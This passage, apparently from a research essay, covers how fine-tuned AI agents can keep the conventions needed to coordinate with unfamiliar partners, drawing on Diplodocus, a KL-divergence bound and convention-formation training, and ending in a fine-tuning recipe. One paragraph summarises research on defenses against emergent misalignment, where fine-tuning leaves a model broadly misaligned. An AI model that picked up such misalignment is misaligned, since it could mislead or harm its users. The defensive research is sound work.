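Developers can also keep an agent close to the conventions that strangers already follow. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* does this for its Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from a model of human play.

When planning, Diplodocus models each player as having one of several possible values of $\lambda$. The higher a player's $\lambda$, the more closely it follows human habits instead of just trying to win. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with a very low $\lambda$. This lets it predict that others will follow human conventions without copying human mistakes itself.

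In games against a mixed group of agents, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. An agent that started from human games but had no penalty scored 15%, and one trained without human games scored 13%. The agent without the penalty became less human-like as training went on, so starting from human conventions wasn't enough to preserve them.

The researchers also held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the agent trained without human games ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

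For language models, the shared prior could be the base model. Suppose companies A and B fine-tune the same base model, and on some prompt each keeps its KL divergence from that model at or below $\varepsilon$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any set of answers then changes by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Each company's change can lower the match probability by no more than this amount, so the total loss is at most

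$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two fine-tuned models match at most 14 percentage points less often than two copies of the base model. If it is 0.001, the limit is 4.5 points. These limits hold even if neither company knows what the other is training its model to do. But a penalty applied only to training prompts doesn't guarantee them on other prompts, and the penalty guarantees no limit for models built on different bases.

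In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested ways to limit emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, but did not measure coordination. A KL penalty on the training data reduced emergent misalignment, but it made the model learn an artificial arithmetic task poorly, because that task required behavior far from the original model's.

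Mixing general instruction examples into the training data interfered less with learning. Random examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. The best overall results came from non-refusal examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty's protection is fragile, because misalignment can spread after a little more training without the penalty.

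### Forming conventions during a conversation

Strangers who talk for a while can create a convention. For example, a person might first describe a waterbed as "the mattress that is filled with liquid" and later as "the liquid-filled mattress". *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) trained language models to shorten their descriptions in this way.

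They found repeated references to the same thing in 2,000 television scripts and turned them into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In 11,106 pairs, the preferred answer used the shorter later reference instead of repeating the original description. Another 10,135 pairs trained the model to keep the full description the first time, when the listener doesn't yet know what the speaker means. They also trained the model to write a special marker before a repeated reference. During this training, a penalty kept the model's probabilities for all other tokens close to the original model's.

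The test was a game in which a speaker repeatedly describes one of four household items without naming it. GPT-4o mini played the listener. Over six repetitions, the trained Gemma 2 9B cut its average message from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, or 26%, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B cut its average from 48.4 to 41.6, or 14%. Both also came to use words more consistently. The original models often wrote longer messages over time and kept introducing new words, and prompts and examples didn't reliably fix this.

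People did better, reaching 17.3 characters by the end. That comparison leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions and had probably misunderstood the instructions.

The training had little effect on general ability. Scores on a broad benchmark rose by 0.2 points for Gemma and fell by 0.8 for Llama. For comparison, a version of the same Llama model that Nvidia had trained for mathematics and reasoning scored 6.3 points lower than the original.

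The trained models communicated more efficiently, but the listener's accuracy started slightly lower than with the original models and ended at about the same level. The researchers note that their training didn't cover returning to a longer description when the listener is confused, which speakers sometimes need to do. That ability would matter more for repairing a clash between two fine-tuned models.

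### A recipe for fine-tuning one model

These methods might protect a model's ability to coordinate during specialized fine-tuning, such as when a company trains a model to buy supplies from other companies' agents.

1. *Test the model before training.* The company pairs it with a copy of itself and with several strangers, including the base model and models from other developers. Some tests should resemble the job, and others should have nothing to do with it. The company keeps some of these strangers out of training.

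2. *Vary the partners.* During practice, different models play the supplier, along with earlier versions of the company's own model. Some write the day before the month and others do the reverse. Some insist on their own format, while others can switch. The task should sometimes go wrong if the model doesn't notice which format its partner is using.

3. *Vary the interfaces.* The company presents the same purchasing functions under different names, argument structures and groupings.

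4. *Anchor the model outside the task.* The company adds a KL penalty on unrelated prompts, such as choosing a meeting place or a file name. It can also mix the base model's own answers to such prompts into the training data.

5. *Repeat the tests.* The company uses the same strangers and questions as before. To make a drop in match probability from 50% to 45% stand out by two standard errors, it needs about 800 independent trials before training and 800 after.

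No published study appears to have tested the full recipe, but there is evidence for parts of it.

| Step | Tested on language models? | Cost in specialized performance |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the partners | Partly, in mathematics debates. The methods above used game-playing agents. | Unknown for language models. ConventionPlay lost up to about 7 points with fixed partners. |
| Vary the interfaces | Yes, with tool schemas | With the original schema, success was 10 points lower after supervised fine-tuning and 1 point lower after reinforcement learning. |
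| Add a KL penalty | Yes, against emergent misalignment, but not for coordination on unrelated prompts | It can prevent the model from learning unfamiliar tasks. |
| Mix in general examples | Yes, against emergent misalignment, but not for coordination | Kaczér and colleagues found that models still learned their new tasks well. |
| Test with strangers | Yes, but not before and after training for a deployment | None, apart from the computing cost |

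If the model gets worse at coordinating with strangers but not with a copy of itself, the company can first state the missing convention, such as the date format, in the prompt. If that doesn't help, it can retrain the model with a stronger anchor or with added partners that use the convention.
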